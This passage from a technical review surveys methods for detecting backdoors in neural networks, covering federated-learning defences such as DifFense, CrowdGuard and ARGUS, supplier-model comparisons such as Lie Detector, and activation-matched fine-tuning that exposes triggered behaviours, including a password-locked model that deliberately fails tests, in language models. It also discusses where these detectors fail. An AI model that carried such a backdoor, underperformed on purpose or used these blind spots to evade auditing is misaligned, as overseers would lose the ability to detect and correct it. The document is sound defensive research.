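One DeepXplore experiment comes closer to an audit. The researchers trained one network on correctly labelled digits and another on a set in which 30% of the nines were labelled "1". DeepXplore then generated images that the first network classified as nines and the second as ones. By searching for training images that resembled these, the researchers identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. This shows that a disagreement between networks can be traced to its cause. However, the researchers already knew which network was clean and which two digits to examine, and they had the training data. The fault also affected ordinary nines, so it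 needed no trigger.

A backdoor that needs a trigger can leave the search without guidance. Many networks set a unit's activation to zero whenever its input is negative. Suppose a backdoor unit becomes active only when at least six of nine particular pixels are bright. On a clean photograph with none of them bright, brightening one leaves the unit at zero, so the calculation doesn't show that brightening it would help. The search would have to brighten six of the nine for some other reason before the backdoor affected the result. Backdoors that respond more gradually should be easier to find.

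An auditor could also alter images to increase the distance between two models' activations rather than between their predictions. DeepXplore does not do this, but the calculation would be similar. With either method, the auditor would have to run the same search on pairs of clean models to get a baseline, because one measured on ordinary images would be far too low.

### Dividing the clients into two groups

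Kim, Chen and Koushanfar (2022), in *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection*, adapted the search to federated learning. Their system, DifFense, gives the server a small set of clean images sorted by class. It handles each class separately:

1. The server runs the images through every client's model and averages each model's predictions, which gives one list of class probabilities per client.
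2. It compresses each list to two numbers and sorts the clients into two groups with similar predictions.
3. It alters the images slightly to increase $\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|$, the distance between the two groups' average predictions.
4. It repeats the first three steps 20 times, forming the groups again each time.

The second step always produces two groups, even when every client is honest, so the server uses an outlier rule to check whether the gap is unusually large. It then excludes flagged clients from the average.

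DifFense compares the models' outputs, not their hidden activations. It can still detect a backdoored model that agrees with the honest ones on ordinary images, because it compares the models on altered images. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the attacker's model assigned these images an unusually high probability of belonging to the attacker's target class. The search seems to have found changes that acted somewhat like the trigger, although the server did not know the trigger or the target.

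The experiments used 50 clients, one to three of them malicious, and the server drew ten for each round. In one attack, the trigger was a white square in the corner of the image. In another, it was a natural feature of some car photographs, such as green paint or a striped wall behind the car, and the attackers trained their models to classify these cars as aeroplanes. DifFense missed no attackers in these experiments. It wrongly excluded 5 to 7% of honest clients, or about one client every two rounds.

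With three attackers and the car trigger, DifFense reduced the shared model's average attack success rate from 24.8% to 1.9%. The rate still peaked at 15.5% late in training, which is puzzling if the server had excluded every attacker. However, the test used altered copies of only 15 photographs, so a clean model that misclassified two of these cars as aeroplanes would score about 13%.

DifFense's main experiments used only 20 images, drawn from all ten classes, and using 50 or 100 did not consistently improve the results. When all 20 came from one or two classes, the false positive rate rose to 8.9%, but DifFense still detected every attacker.

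The attackers were probably easier to spot than they had to be. An attacker multiplied its change to the model by ten, or by a smaller factor when several attackers shared a round, to increase its influence on the average. This moves the submitted model well away from the others. Kim and colleagues did not test attackers who left their changes at normal size and planted the backdoor gradually.

The search may also need more access than DifFense is meant to have. Kim and colleagues present DifFense as suitable for servers that can't read the clients' weights because of encryption, and can only submit inputs and receive predictions. But working out how to alter an image requires the slope of each prediction with respect to each pixel, which is usually calculated from the weights. A server without them could estimate the slopes by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how the predictions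 change. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so for 20 images, 20 steps and ten clients this would take about 12 million extra predictions per round.

### Testing on the clients' own data

Federated clients have real data, which the server lacks. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) has clients use this data to examine one another's models. The clients' images rarely or never contain the trigger, so CrowdGuard relies on the backdoor's side effects. The paper argues that an attacker can keep a model's final answers normal but cannot hide the backdoor in every layer without weakening it.

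When models are sent to other clients, a dishonest recipient could use a hospital's model to infer facts about the hospital's patients. CrowdGuard therefore runs the comparison in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The hardware lets the server confirm which code is running there before sending a model, and clients can check the server in the same way.

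Inside this environment, each client compares the models as follows:

1. It runs its images through the shared model from the start of the round and through every client's newly trained model, and records the output of every layer.
2. For each image and layer, it measures how far the new model's output is from the shared model's. It does this twice, with cosine and Euclidean distance.
3. It divides each distance by the corresponding distance for its own model, which it knows to be honest.
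4. It subtracts 1 from the ratio and squares the result, but keeps the original sign.
5. It averages the scores over images with the same label, and keeps the averages for different labels separate.

If $d_m$ is the distance for model $m$ and $d_{\text{own}}$ is the distance for the client's own model, the score before averaging is

$$h = \operatorname{sign}(r-1)\,(r-1)^2, \qquad r = \frac{d_m}{d_{\text{own}}}$$

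The table works this out for one image and one layer, with invented distances.

| Model | Distance from the shared model | Ratio to the client's own model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's own | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.01 |
| B | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

Model B's ratio exceeds 1 by five times as much as A's, so its squared excess is 25 times as large. Each ratio divides by the client's own distance, which roughly measures how far one round of honest training moves this layer on these images. The measure is rough because the client's own training data may be unusual. But Rieger and colleagues found that ratios worked better than plain distances, which did not clearly separate the poisoned models from the clean ones.

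The client then reduces each model's scores to a single number, its position along the direction in which the models vary most. It uses statistical tests to check whether the numbers above the median are distributed differently from those below it, and whether any are extreme. If it finds a difference, the client divides the models into two groups, removes the smaller one and tests the rest again. It stops when it finds nothing unusual or has removed almost half of the models. Repeating the tests helps when attackers have planted different backdoors, because removing the models with the most obvious backdoor can make the next one easier to detect.

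Each client sends the server a ballot that accepts or rejects every model. The hardware guarantees the code each client runs, but a dishonest client can still influence its ballot by supplying false images. Counting the votes for each model separately can fail when many clients are dishonest. With 11 honest clients and nine malicious ones who accept everything, the vote ties at ten to ten if one honest client mistakenly accepts a poisoned model. In the researchers' test of simple voting, such a tie let the poisoned model through. CrowdGuard instead divides the ballots into two groups by similarity, discards the smaller group, and adopts the most common complete ballot in the larger one. This kept out all nine poisoned models in the same test.

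### CrowdGuard's results and costs

In the standard experiment, nine of 20 clients were malicious and each client had 2,560 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 80%. CrowdGuard rejected all nine poisoned models and accepted all 11 clean ones, which reduced the rate to zero.

CrowdGuard did equally well in nearly every other experiment. Rieger and colleagues varied the clients' data from an even mixture of the ten classes to images of only one class per client. They also tried 100 clients with 49 attackers, different triggers and several backdoors at once, and CrowdGuard still made no mistakes. In one experiment with no attackers, 40% of the clients shared the same main class, and CrowdGuard did not mistake the others for attackers.

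CrowdGuard's results on uneven data are much better than FedDebug's, which averaged 32% in its retest. The experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but CrowdGuard has clear advantages. It uses real photographs where FedDebug uses noise, measures the size of changes in every layer, and has the shared model as a common reference.

The one exception was the first round of training, when the shared model still had random weights. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but the results table indicates that it rejected every clean one. By the next round, CrowdGuard was making no errors. The attack failed in the first round anyway, probably because training was still changing all the models so much.

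Perfect scores in so many settings are strong evidence that these backdoors had side effects on clean images. But most of the scores seem to come from a single round, so each is based on few decisions. Even if CrowdGuard wrongly rejected 24% of clean models, it would still have a 5% chance of accepting all 11 in one round. The number of settings makes an error rate that high very unlikely overall, but most of them used the same dataset and type of network.

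The backdoors were also strong. Every attacker's own model had a 100% attack success rate, and at least 10% of the attacker's training images were poisoned. In one type of attack, the attacker mislabeled every image of a class, so any honest client with images from that class already had the trigger in its data. The pixel-patch experiment is a better test of side effects, and CrowdGuard passed that too.

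Checking 20 models took a client 29.5 seconds on average in the protected environment, compared with 18.1 seconds on an ordinary processor and 12.8 with a graphics processor. Running the models took most of the time in the protected environment. The amount of data sent is a bigger obstacle in large federations, because every client has to receive every other client's model. This requires 380 transfers per round with 20 clients and 9,900 with 100.

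Memory could also be a problem. A client has to store up to 94,218 numbers per image at once, or nearly a gigabyte for 2,560 images at four bytes per number. CrowdGuard therefore suits a few hospitals or companies with powerful computers better than thousands of phones. A large federation could let only some clients do the checking, but most of the clients it picked might be malicious.

Rieger and colleagues also tested an earlier system, BaFFLe, in which clients check the shared model's predictions after the server has averaged the updates. The attack success rate was 80% with BaFFLe and 0% with CrowdGuard. BaFFLe examines only the final layer, which an attacker tries hardest to keep normal.

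### Neighbours who compare triggers

Decentralised learning has no server. Each participant trains a model, exchanges it with a few neighbours in a network and averages the models it receives. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGUS, a system in which neighbours help one another check the models they receive.

Each participant first tries to reconstruct a trigger. For every class, it calculates which pixels would most increase the model's score for that class, then refines the pattern over a few steps. This requires only one labelled image per class. If the best pattern makes the model assign more than half of the images to the pattern's target class, the participant treats the model as suspicious.

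This check alone produces too many false alarms when participants have different data. A neighbour whose photographs are mostly of dogs will send a model that tends to predict "dog", and adding a meaningless pattern to other images may be enough to make the model classify them as dogs. In experiments with CIFAR-10, where only two of the 16 participants were attackers, participants who relied on their own checks rejected 43.5% of all updates when the data was evenly distributed and over 80% when it was very uneven.

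ARGUS therefore collects the patterns that the sender's other neighbours found in the same model. If the model has a backdoor, these patterns should resemble the real trigger and so resemble one another. Patterns from false alarms depend on each neighbour's own images, so they tend to be unrelated. This reverses ordinary differential testing, because several testers examine one model and agreement between them is the sign of a fault.

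To decide whether two patterns agree, Biswas and colleagues use a similarity threshold that they calculate without any training data. They generate 10,000 pairs of smooth random patterns, keep the strongest 5% of the pixels in each pattern, and measure how similar the two patterns in each pair are. The threshold is the similarity that only 1% of random pairs exceed. For CIFAR-10 it is 0.42 on a scale where identical patterns score 1.

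With this second check, participants rejected about 14% of updates when the data was very uneven, which is close to the attackers' actual share. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 78.0% to 6.9% with very uneven data and from 72.4% to 1.7% with moderately uneven data. On two other image datasets it fell to zero. Accuracy on clean images stayed within five percentage points of the accuracy of a defence that knew who the attackers were.

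The false positive rates were less consistent. ARGUS wrongly rejected at most 2.4% of honest updates in CIFAR-10 tests with eight different triggers, but between 27% and 40% in the same tests on handwritten characters. Accuracy on the handwritten characters hardly fell, because participants still received enough honest updates to learn from. That error rate is tolerable for a defence if training still works, but too high for an auditor who has to identify the backdoored model.

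ARGUS also needs an honest witness to confirm a participant's suspicion of an attacker. In one experiment, a participant had no such witness because it was the attacker's only honest neighbour. The attack success rate on its model was 15.8%, compared with an average of 5.4% for all honest participants. In a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, the rate reached 48.5% for two participants without an honest witness. In both cases, the damage stayed local.

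ARGUS sends very little extra data, but reconstructing triggers is slow because the search has to try every class. With ARGUS, a round took 3.7 times as long on the handwritten characters, which have 62 classes, and nine times as long on a dataset with 200 classes. ARGUS also looks only for small patches, so it does not cover triggers such as green cars.

*Beyond Passive Aggregation* (2026) proposes that participants in decentralised learning test the models they receive by running them on random or private inputs and looking for abnormal predictions and activation patterns. Keeping the inputs secret should make it harder for an attacker to train a model that behaves normally on them.

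### What each kind of input requires

The choice of inputs depends partly on what the auditor has.

| Inputs | Images | Labels | Access to the models | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (FedDefender) | None | None | Activations | No |
| Images altered to make one model disagree (DeepXplore) | Some ordinary images | None | Weights | No |
| Images altered to separate two groups (DifFense) | About 20 clean images | One per image | Predictions, and weights for an efficient search | No |
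| Participants' own data (CrowdGuard) | Each client's dataset | One per image | Activations in every layer | Yes, for clients and server |
| Reconstructed triggers (ARGUS) | One per class | One per image | Weights | No |

Three of these methods use labels, but DifFense and CrowdGuard use them mainly to group similar images, not to check whether a model's answers are right. An auditor without labels could probably group images by the class that most of the models predict, and so keep the main advantage of differential testing. Pei and colleagues labelled new training images by majority vote, and backdoored models should mostly predict the same classes as clean ones on ordinary images.

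CrowdGuard needs trusted hardware because its images and models belong to different parties. An auditor who already has all the models and some suitable images could make the same measurements on one ordinary computer, if the models share a starting point. Most of these comparisons still need activations or weights, which a company that offers its model only through an online service normally doesn't provide.

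An auditor with full access can both run ordinary images and search for revealing ones. But both methods may fail on the same backdoor. If the backdoor's units stay at zero on every clean image, there are no side effects to measure and the search has no gradient to follow.

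## Comparing models from separate suppliers

FedDefender and CrowdGuard compare models that began a round of training with the same weights. A company that pays an outside supplier to train a model has no such models to compare it with. If it ordered the same model from a second supplier, the two models would start from different random weights, so their units would not match. A disagreement between only two models also would not show which one was backdoored.

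*Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for the customer to compare the two models and still decide whom to blame. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no second supplier. A consumer protection authority trains its own clean and poisoned models and compares the supplier's model with them.

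### Searching for a patch that separates two models

In Lie Detector, the customer gives both suppliers the same data, architecture and training settings. Either supplier may secretly poison the data before training. When the two models arrive, the customer tests them as follows:

1. Using about 1,000 clean images, search for a small patch that makes the models process the images differently and pushes the output towards a target, such as the class "aeroplane".
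2. If the search finds no effective patch, accept both models.
3. Otherwise, fine-tune both models on a tenth of the clean data.
4. Measure the patch's attack success rate in each model before and after fine-tuning, and flag any model in which it falls by more than 20 percentage points.

The patch consists of a mask $m$, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern $p$, which supplies the new values. A clean image $x$ becomes

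$$x' = m \odot p + (1-m) \odot x$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The search adjusts $m$ and $p$ to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\alpha \, \text{CKA} + \beta \, \ell_{\text{target}} + \lambda\,(\|m\|_1 + \|p\|_1)$$

The first term is the CKA between the two models' activations on the patched images, which doesn't require matching units. The second is small when the patch produces the target output, and the third penalises large patches. (The preprint's own formula has the first two signs reversed for a classifier, so it would look for patches that make the models agree and avoid the target. The explanation around it makes the intention clear.)

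Fine-tuning is necessary because a search can often find a pattern that changes a clean network's answers, even though nobody planted it. Wang and colleagues expect further training on clean data to weaken a planted backdoor much more than an accidental weakness. For example, a patch might make model A classify 95% of images as aeroplanes and model B 60%. If fine-tuning reduces these rates to 40% and 52%, the customer flags A, because its rate fell by 55 points and B's by only eight.

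This last test examines each model separately, so the customer can blame one supplier, both or neither without needing a majority. Comparing the models only helps to find the patch.

### Detection rates and false positives

Wang and colleagues tested Lie Detector on ResNet-18, an image classifier, and on two larger models: CLIP, which matches images with captions, and LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images.

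| Model | Tests | Models per attack | Backdoored models detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3 attacks on 2 datasets | 20 clean, 20 backdoored | 97.5–100% | 0–5% |
| CLIP | 3 attacks on 2 datasets | 10 clean, 10 backdoored | 90–100% | 0–5% |
| LLaVA | 2 attacks on 2 datasets | 10 clean, 10 backdoored | 90–95% | 0–10% |

The advantage over earlier detectors was clearest on LLaVA, where the best earlier one detected 80 to 85% of backdoored models. Wang and colleagues' NeurIPS paper reports improvements over earlier methods of 4.4% for supervised learning, 1.7% for self-supervised learning and 10.6% for models like LLaVA. The preprint, the source of the table, gave 5.4%, 1.6% and 11.9%, so some of its figures evidently changed before publication.

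Some of the preprint's percentages can't be simple counts. A detection rate of 97.5% among 20 backdoored models would be 19.5 models, and a false positive rate of 5% among ten clean ones would be half a model. These percentages could be averages over repeated runs. Wang and colleagues write that Lie Detector detected every backdoored model across six architectures, but their table lists detection rates of 90% for CLIP and LLaVA and 80% for MiniGPT-4, another model that answers questions about images.

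Some of the attacks on ResNet-18 used triggers that a small patch could not reproduce. One blended a pattern into the pictures, and another, called ISSBA, gave every image its own invisible trigger. Lie Detector still found nearly all of these backdoors. Its search may have found other patterns that led to the attacker's class, so an auditor can't assume that the recovered patch is the real trigger.

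The method depends on the fine-tuning step. In an experiment without it, the patch search alone detected 90 to 100% of backdoored models but also flagged 10 to 30% of clean ones.

| Model | False positive rate, patch search only | False positive rate, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 0% |
| VGG16 | 20% | 0% |
| CLIP | 20% | 0% |
| CoCoOp | 20% | 0% |
| LLaVA | 20% | 0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30% | 0% |

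Fine-tuning removed the false positives without lowering the detection rate.

This experiment removed the fine-tuning but kept the comparison, so it does not show how much the second model contributed. DECREE, an earlier method that searches for triggers without a second model, detected 90 to 97.5% of the backdoored ResNet-18 models, so ordering a second model may have added little for that network. DECREE did much worse on LLaVA, at 45 to 60%, but it also differs from Lie Detector in other ways, so the second model may not explain the gap between the two methods.

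### Does lower CKA mean different behaviour?

Wang and colleagues justify the search with what they call a theorem, that the CKA between two independently trained models is proportional to how consistently they perform a task. They don't prove it, and a small example shows that it isn't always true.

Suppose a network has two units in its last hidden layer and predicts "car" if the first is more active and "face" if the second is. A clean model gives a car the activations (1, 0) and a face (0, 1). In the backdoored model, the trigger adds 5 to the second unit, so the same two pictures produce (1, 5) and (0, 6), and the model classifies both as faces. CKA subtracts each unit's average before comparing the models, which removes the added 5, so CKA is exactly 1 even though the models disagree about the car. Only the target-output term could guide the search to this trigger.

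CKA can also be low when two models behave alike. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines two representations as similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. They are equally useful for the task if neither contains information about the correct answer that the other lacks. The paper proves that the first condition implies the second, but not the reverse. Two honest suppliers' models could recognise stop signs equally well while one keeps information about the background and the other discards it.

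The proof also assumes the best possible classifier on top of each representation, and a backdoored model may not have one. In the car and face example, the shifted activations still distinguish the two pictures perfectly, so a customer could recover the right answers by retraining the final layer.

Experiments on real models have found only a limited link between CKA and performance. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compared 64 vision models. On datasets limited to one kind of subject, such as flowers, models with similar activations also tended to have similar accuracy. The link was weak on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, where many pairs of accurate models had low CKA. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, found little research on the relationship between activations and behaviour, and no measure that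 was consistently best at tracking that relationship.

The method depends on triggers lowering CKA, which they apparently did in the experiments, and not on the theorem being true. In the fourth layer of ResNet-18, CKA was 0.872 for clean models and 0.427 for backdoored ones. The gap was much smaller in the first layer (0.974 against 0.945), so Wang and colleagues used the fourth layer for the search.

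The drop in the later layer could largely reflect the change in the model's answers. A clean model still groups patched photographs by what they show, while a backdoored one groups them all with the target class. According to *Dogs aren’t Cars*, when the images come from many categories, CKA mostly reflects whether the models agree about those categories, so it measures shared competence at the task more than shared representation. CKA would then be good at detecting triggers that disrupt the categories, but much less useful for backdoors with subtler effects.

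The chance similarity that Gröger and colleagues found in wide layers is also a concern, because 1,000 images are few for a wide layer. It raises the lowest score a patch can reach, so it may hide part of the difference that the search is meant to increase.

### What the customer has to assume

Lie Detector is only partly label-free. The target-output term requires a target class, so an auditor who doesn't know which class the attacker chose would have to try each one. For LLaVA, the formula uses the attacker's target text, which is much harder to guess because the possible sentences are almost unlimited. The customer also needs labelled images to fine-tune a classifier. It is reasonable to assume the customer has labels, since they supplied the training data, but this requirement makes the method less useful to an outside auditor.

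Wang and colleagues assume that the suppliers do not know how the customer will test the models. They write that this keeps the method robust against adaptive attacks, but it only excludes such attacks by assumption. A backdoor that survives fine-tuning would pass the 20-point test even if the search recovered its trigger perfectly.

The suppliers' models must also have different faults. If both models respond to the same trigger in the same way, the trigger might not lower the CKA between them, and then the first term would not help the search find it. The search might still find it through the target-output term, and fine-tuning could then expose both models. Wang and colleagues list two backdoored models as a possible case, but their results do not cover it.

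Even two honest suppliers could produce such a pair, if some of the training images that the customer gave them were already poisoned.

### Measuring a supplier against a known pool

Berta and colleagues remove the need for an independent second supplier. In their scenario, the authority poses as an ordinary customer and orders a model from a training service. The authority specifies the dataset and the training procedure, so it can repeat the training on its own trusted computers. It can't expect an exact copy, because parallel processing and rounding make training hard to reproduce, and a dishonest supplier could blame these effects for differences caused by tampering.

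The study concerns semantic backdoors, which are triggered by what a picture shows rather than by an added patch that a search could reconstruct. A supplier could add photographs of fruit and vegetables to the training data and label them "horse". The model would still recognise horses correctly, but it would also classify a banana as a horse.

The authority works in four steps:

1. It trains 14 clean models, changing only the random seeds for the starting weights and the order of the data.
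2. It trains 14 poisoned models, each with unrelated images added to one class. It does not know which images the supplier might use, so it chooses its own.
3. It measures the supplier's model against each clean model and takes the median distance as the score.
4. It flags the supplier's model if the score exceeds a threshold that separates its own clean and poisoned models as well as possible.

The distance uses logits, the scores that a classifier calculates for each class before converting them to probabilities. If $z_A(x)$ and $z_B(x)$ are two models' logits for image $x$, the recommended distance is

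$$d(A,B) = \operatorname{std}_x\left(1 - \frac{z_A(x) \cdot z_B(x)}{\|z_A(x)\| \, \|z_B(x)\|}\right)$$

which is the standard deviation of the cosine distance over a set of images. Berta and colleagues also tried the mean, median and maximum, and found the standard deviation the most reliable overall. It is large when two models agree closely on most images and differ sharply on a few, which may be why it suits backdoors.

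Strictly speaking, comparing logits means comparing outputs, not hidden activations. It avoids the problem of matching units because each logit belongs to a named class, such as "horse", that means the same thing in every model. Logits also contain more information than the final answer. Two models can both label a picture "car" but give different scores to "horse" or "lorry", so the comparison can find differences on ordinary images that both models classify correctly.

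To choose the threshold, the authority uses Youden's J:

$$J = \text{share of poisoned models flagged} + \text{share of clean models passed} - 1$$

Guessing gives a $J$ of about 0, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose the clean models in the pool score between 0.08 and 0.13, and the poisoned ones between 0.19 and 0.40. Any threshold between 0.13 and 0.19 separates them perfectly, so the authority takes the midpoint, 0.16. A supplier's model with a score of 0.12 would pass. Using the median limits the effect of one unusual clean model on the score.

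### How well the pool separates clean from poisoned

Berta and colleagues tested the method by removing one model at a time from the pool and classifying it using the rest. They used CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, which has larger photographs and also ten classes. Some pools used adversarial training, which repeatedly alters the training images slightly to cause mistakes so that the model learns to resist small changes. The table gives $J$ for distances computed on ordinary test images.

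| Training | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Adversarial, changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial, changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value | 1.00 | 0.86 |

A $J$ of 0.86 means the method classified 26 of the 28 models correctly. Even a perfect score on 28 models is statistically compatible with a true $J$ of about 0.8. Berta and colleagues recommend that the authority require adversarial training, because it made clean and poisoned models easier to tell apart.

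K-Arm, a detector that searches for small triggers, had a $J$ of at most 0.36 on the same models. Lie Detector's search also favours small patches, so it may have similar trouble with semantic backdoors, although nobody appears to have tested this.

With other network architectures, $J$ was 0.86 or more using test images, but it was lower on other datasets. On Imagewoof, which consists of dog breeds, $J$ was 0.43 with test images and 0.79 with images altered to cause errors. On photographs of 100 people's faces, it was 0.50 with test images and 0.71 with training images. An authority can use its pool to find which images work best for its dataset. It should then check that choice on models it didn't use to make it, since picking the best of several results makes a method look better than it is.

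Berta and colleagues also generated images from the suspect model. They searched for realistic pictures that the model confidently assigned to a class, but whose last-hidden-layer activations differed from those of the class's normal members. For a model trained to call fruit and vegetables horses, the generated "horses" looked like fruit. On most of the ordinary tests, these images did no better than test images, and on the faces they failed almost completely, with a $J$ of 0.07.

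Generated images were more useful when suppliers tried to evade the comparison. In one test, 15 of the 25 poisoned models came from simulated suppliers who had trained them to imitate a clean model's logits. With a pool of 180 models, $J$ was 0.72 with generated images and 0.48 with test images.

### What the labelled pool buys

An authority with a labelled pool knows how much honest models vary and how far known backdoors move a model away from them, so it can estimate its error rates before it tests any supplier's model. A customer with only two models has no baseline and depends on the 20-point rule, which may not suit every dataset or architecture. The authority also doesn't need most of the suppliers' models to be clean, because it trained the reference models itself.

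The poisoned half of the pool helps only if its backdoors resemble those a supplier might plant. The test backdoors used different images from those in the rest of the pool, so the method does not depend on guessing the exact trigger. But they all added unrelated pictures to a class, and a supplier could plant a very different kind of backdoor. The clean half would still provide a baseline then, but the threshold might be wrong.

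Berta and colleagues estimate that the pool costs about 100 times as much as training one model. This is plausible for 28 models with adversarial training. If the trainer takes three steps to alter each batch of images and a fourth to update the model, the pool costs as much as about 112 ordinary training runs. The authority can reuse the pool for many suppliers as long as the task stays secret, and a smaller pool may be enough, since performance improved little as the pool grew beyond the smallest sizes. Lie Detector requires one extra model and some fine-tuning, so a single customer is more likely to be able to afford it.

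A large distance can also have a cause other than a backdoor. For example, a supplier who stops training early to save money could produce an unusual model. Berta and colleagues point out that customers would want to know about this too, but an authority that accused the supplier of planting a backdoor would be wrong.

Mystery shopping tests a model that nobody will use, so a supplier could give the authority a clean model and plant a backdoor in the next customer's, especially if it suspected a test. Lie Detector has the advantage of examining the models that the customer receives, though its evidence about each one is weaker.

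Both methods require the customer or authority to specify the training data, so they don't cover suppliers that sell models trained on their own private data, as most developers of large language models do. No second supplier could train on the same data, and the authority could not build a suitable pool.

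## Comparing language models

An auditor can seldom commission a second language model trained on the same data as the suspect, but often has a closely related model, because many models are fine-tunes of a few public base models. The auditor can compare the suspect with its base, with other fine-tunes of that base (its siblings), or with a public model from another family. These comparisons often involve only two models, whereas a federated server might compare dozens of clients.

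Fine-tuning changes a model's activations in many harmless ways, and ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger. An auditor who subtracts the base model's activations from the suspect model's will therefore see mostly these harmless changes.

### Training a reference to imitate the suspect

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai remove most of the harmless differences by training the reference model to imitate the suspect. The auditor needs a public model, which the method assumes is clean, and works as follows:

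1. Collect about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The researchers took theirs from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots.
2. Run the suspect on these prompts and save its activations in every layer.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the public model until its activations are as close as possible to the suspect's.
4. Run both models on a broader set of prompts and rank these by the difference that remains.

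The third step looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_l \left\| h_l^{R(\theta)}(x) - h_l^{S}(x) \right\|_2^2$$

where $X$ is the set of ordinary prompts, and $h_l^{S}(x)$ and $h_l^{R(\theta)}(x)$ are the suspect's and the reference's activations in layer $l$. Activations grow with depth, so the last layers would dominate this sum. The researchers therefore divide each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activations. They also match the activations at every token of the prompt, because this often helps the reference to generalise.

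For the ranking, they use only the last token. The cosine score of a prompt is

$$s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_l \left( 1 - \frac{h_l^{R}(x) \cdot h_l^{S}(x)}{\|h_l^{R}(x)\| \, \|h_l^{S}(x)\|} \right)$$

The auditor does not have to generate any replies or judge whether they are harmful.

The method relies on the trigger being rare. The 10,000 prompts almost certainly don't contain it, so the reference learns how the suspect handles recipes and coding questions but not how it handles the trigger. A large difference on a new prompt then suggests that the suspect is doing something the reference did not learn from those prompts. This could be a backdoor, but the reference may also match the suspect poorly on any subject that the prompts hardly cover.

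### Trigger prompts and their neighbours

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts each. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover a broad range of ordinary requests. The researchers did not tell it about any backdoor, but they did specify a few groups close to the triggers, which they would expect to find in any large collection. They convert a group's average score $\bar{s}(G)$ to a z-score,

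$$z(G) = \frac{\bar{s}(G) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for benign prompts.

They tested eight backdoored models. They trained four themselves from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and other groups released the other four. The table gives z-scores for prompts that contain the trigger and for near-misses, which resemble the trigger but should not set off the backdoor.

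| Model | Trigger | Trigger z-score | Near-miss z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Sexist replies | Openly racist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic exploitation | Signs of acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Political slant | A claim to work for the US government, with a question about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Sleeper agent | A tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
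| BEEAR-5 | Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* around the request | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 3 | A secret string at the end of the prompt | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 5 | Another secret string | 95.1 | 5.9 |

Every trigger scored far above 1.645, the cut-off for the top 5% of a normal distribution. But an auditor doesn't have the trigger, so the scores for related prompts matter more in practice.

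The Harry Potter model shows how related prompts can help identify a trigger. When a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter, the model ignores the request and replies with a Voldemort quotation. Mentioning the books is not enough to activate the backdoor. Two of the 518 groups are close to this trigger. Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession had a z-score of 6.06, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise had a z-score of 2.74. Neither group activated the backdoor, but together they suggest that the trigger is obsession with Harry Potter.

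A z-score of 6.06 corresponds to a cosine distance of about 0.0040, compared with an average of 0.0017 across the 518 groups. The difference is small in absolute terms, but it stands out because the reference matches the suspect so closely elsewhere. The z-score of 2.74 is much weaker evidence, because one or two of a clean model's 518 groups would exceed it by chance if the scores followed a normal distribution. An auditor would have good reason to investigate the Harry Potter group, and might then notice that the other group fits the same pattern.

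The political model needs two conditions at once, and the ranking picked up each one separately. Prompts about education policy scored 3.14 and prompts from someone claiming to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.01, but both scores are close to what chance could produce among so many groups. The romantic model gave a clearer result, with scores of 6.77 for the recent death of a parent and 6.40 for a serious diagnosis in the family.

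Haselhorst and colleagues attribute these scores to the backdoor's selectivity. To avoid firing on the wrong prompts, the backdoored model has to distinguish near-misses from real triggers, which the reference model never learned to do. The training data could also explain the scores. The four models from the researchers' own lab were trained on about as many near-miss examples as triggered ones, so fine-tuning on the topic could by itself have changed their activations. Either cause would lead the auditor to the right topic, but the signal might be weaker if an attacker used fewer near-misses.

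The high scores do not simply come from prompts that stand out in every model. The groups relevant to a model's backdoor ranked well above chance for that model and usually below chance for the others. Most of the exceptions were models whose high-scoring groups all contained harmful requests.

The signal also appeared early in the Harry Potter model, where related prompts entered the top 5% within the first few dozen steps of backdoor training, while the backdoor was still misfiring. The method can find other hidden behaviours. For a model trained to fail multiple-choice tests unless the prompt contained a password, ordinary multiple-choice questions had a z-score of 12.7.

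### Limits of activation matching

The two SPY Lab models have an arbitrary string as their trigger, so an auditor can't approach it by trying prompts on related subjects. Both models still looked unusual because requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats were among their highest-scoring groups, which could be a sign that someone had tampered with their refusals. But the reference was Meta's own Llama 2 chat model, which had learned to refuse separately, and honest developers can train models to refuse in different ways, so some difference on harmful requests is normal. The researchers think the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary variation, but they have no formal test to distinguish tampering from such variation.

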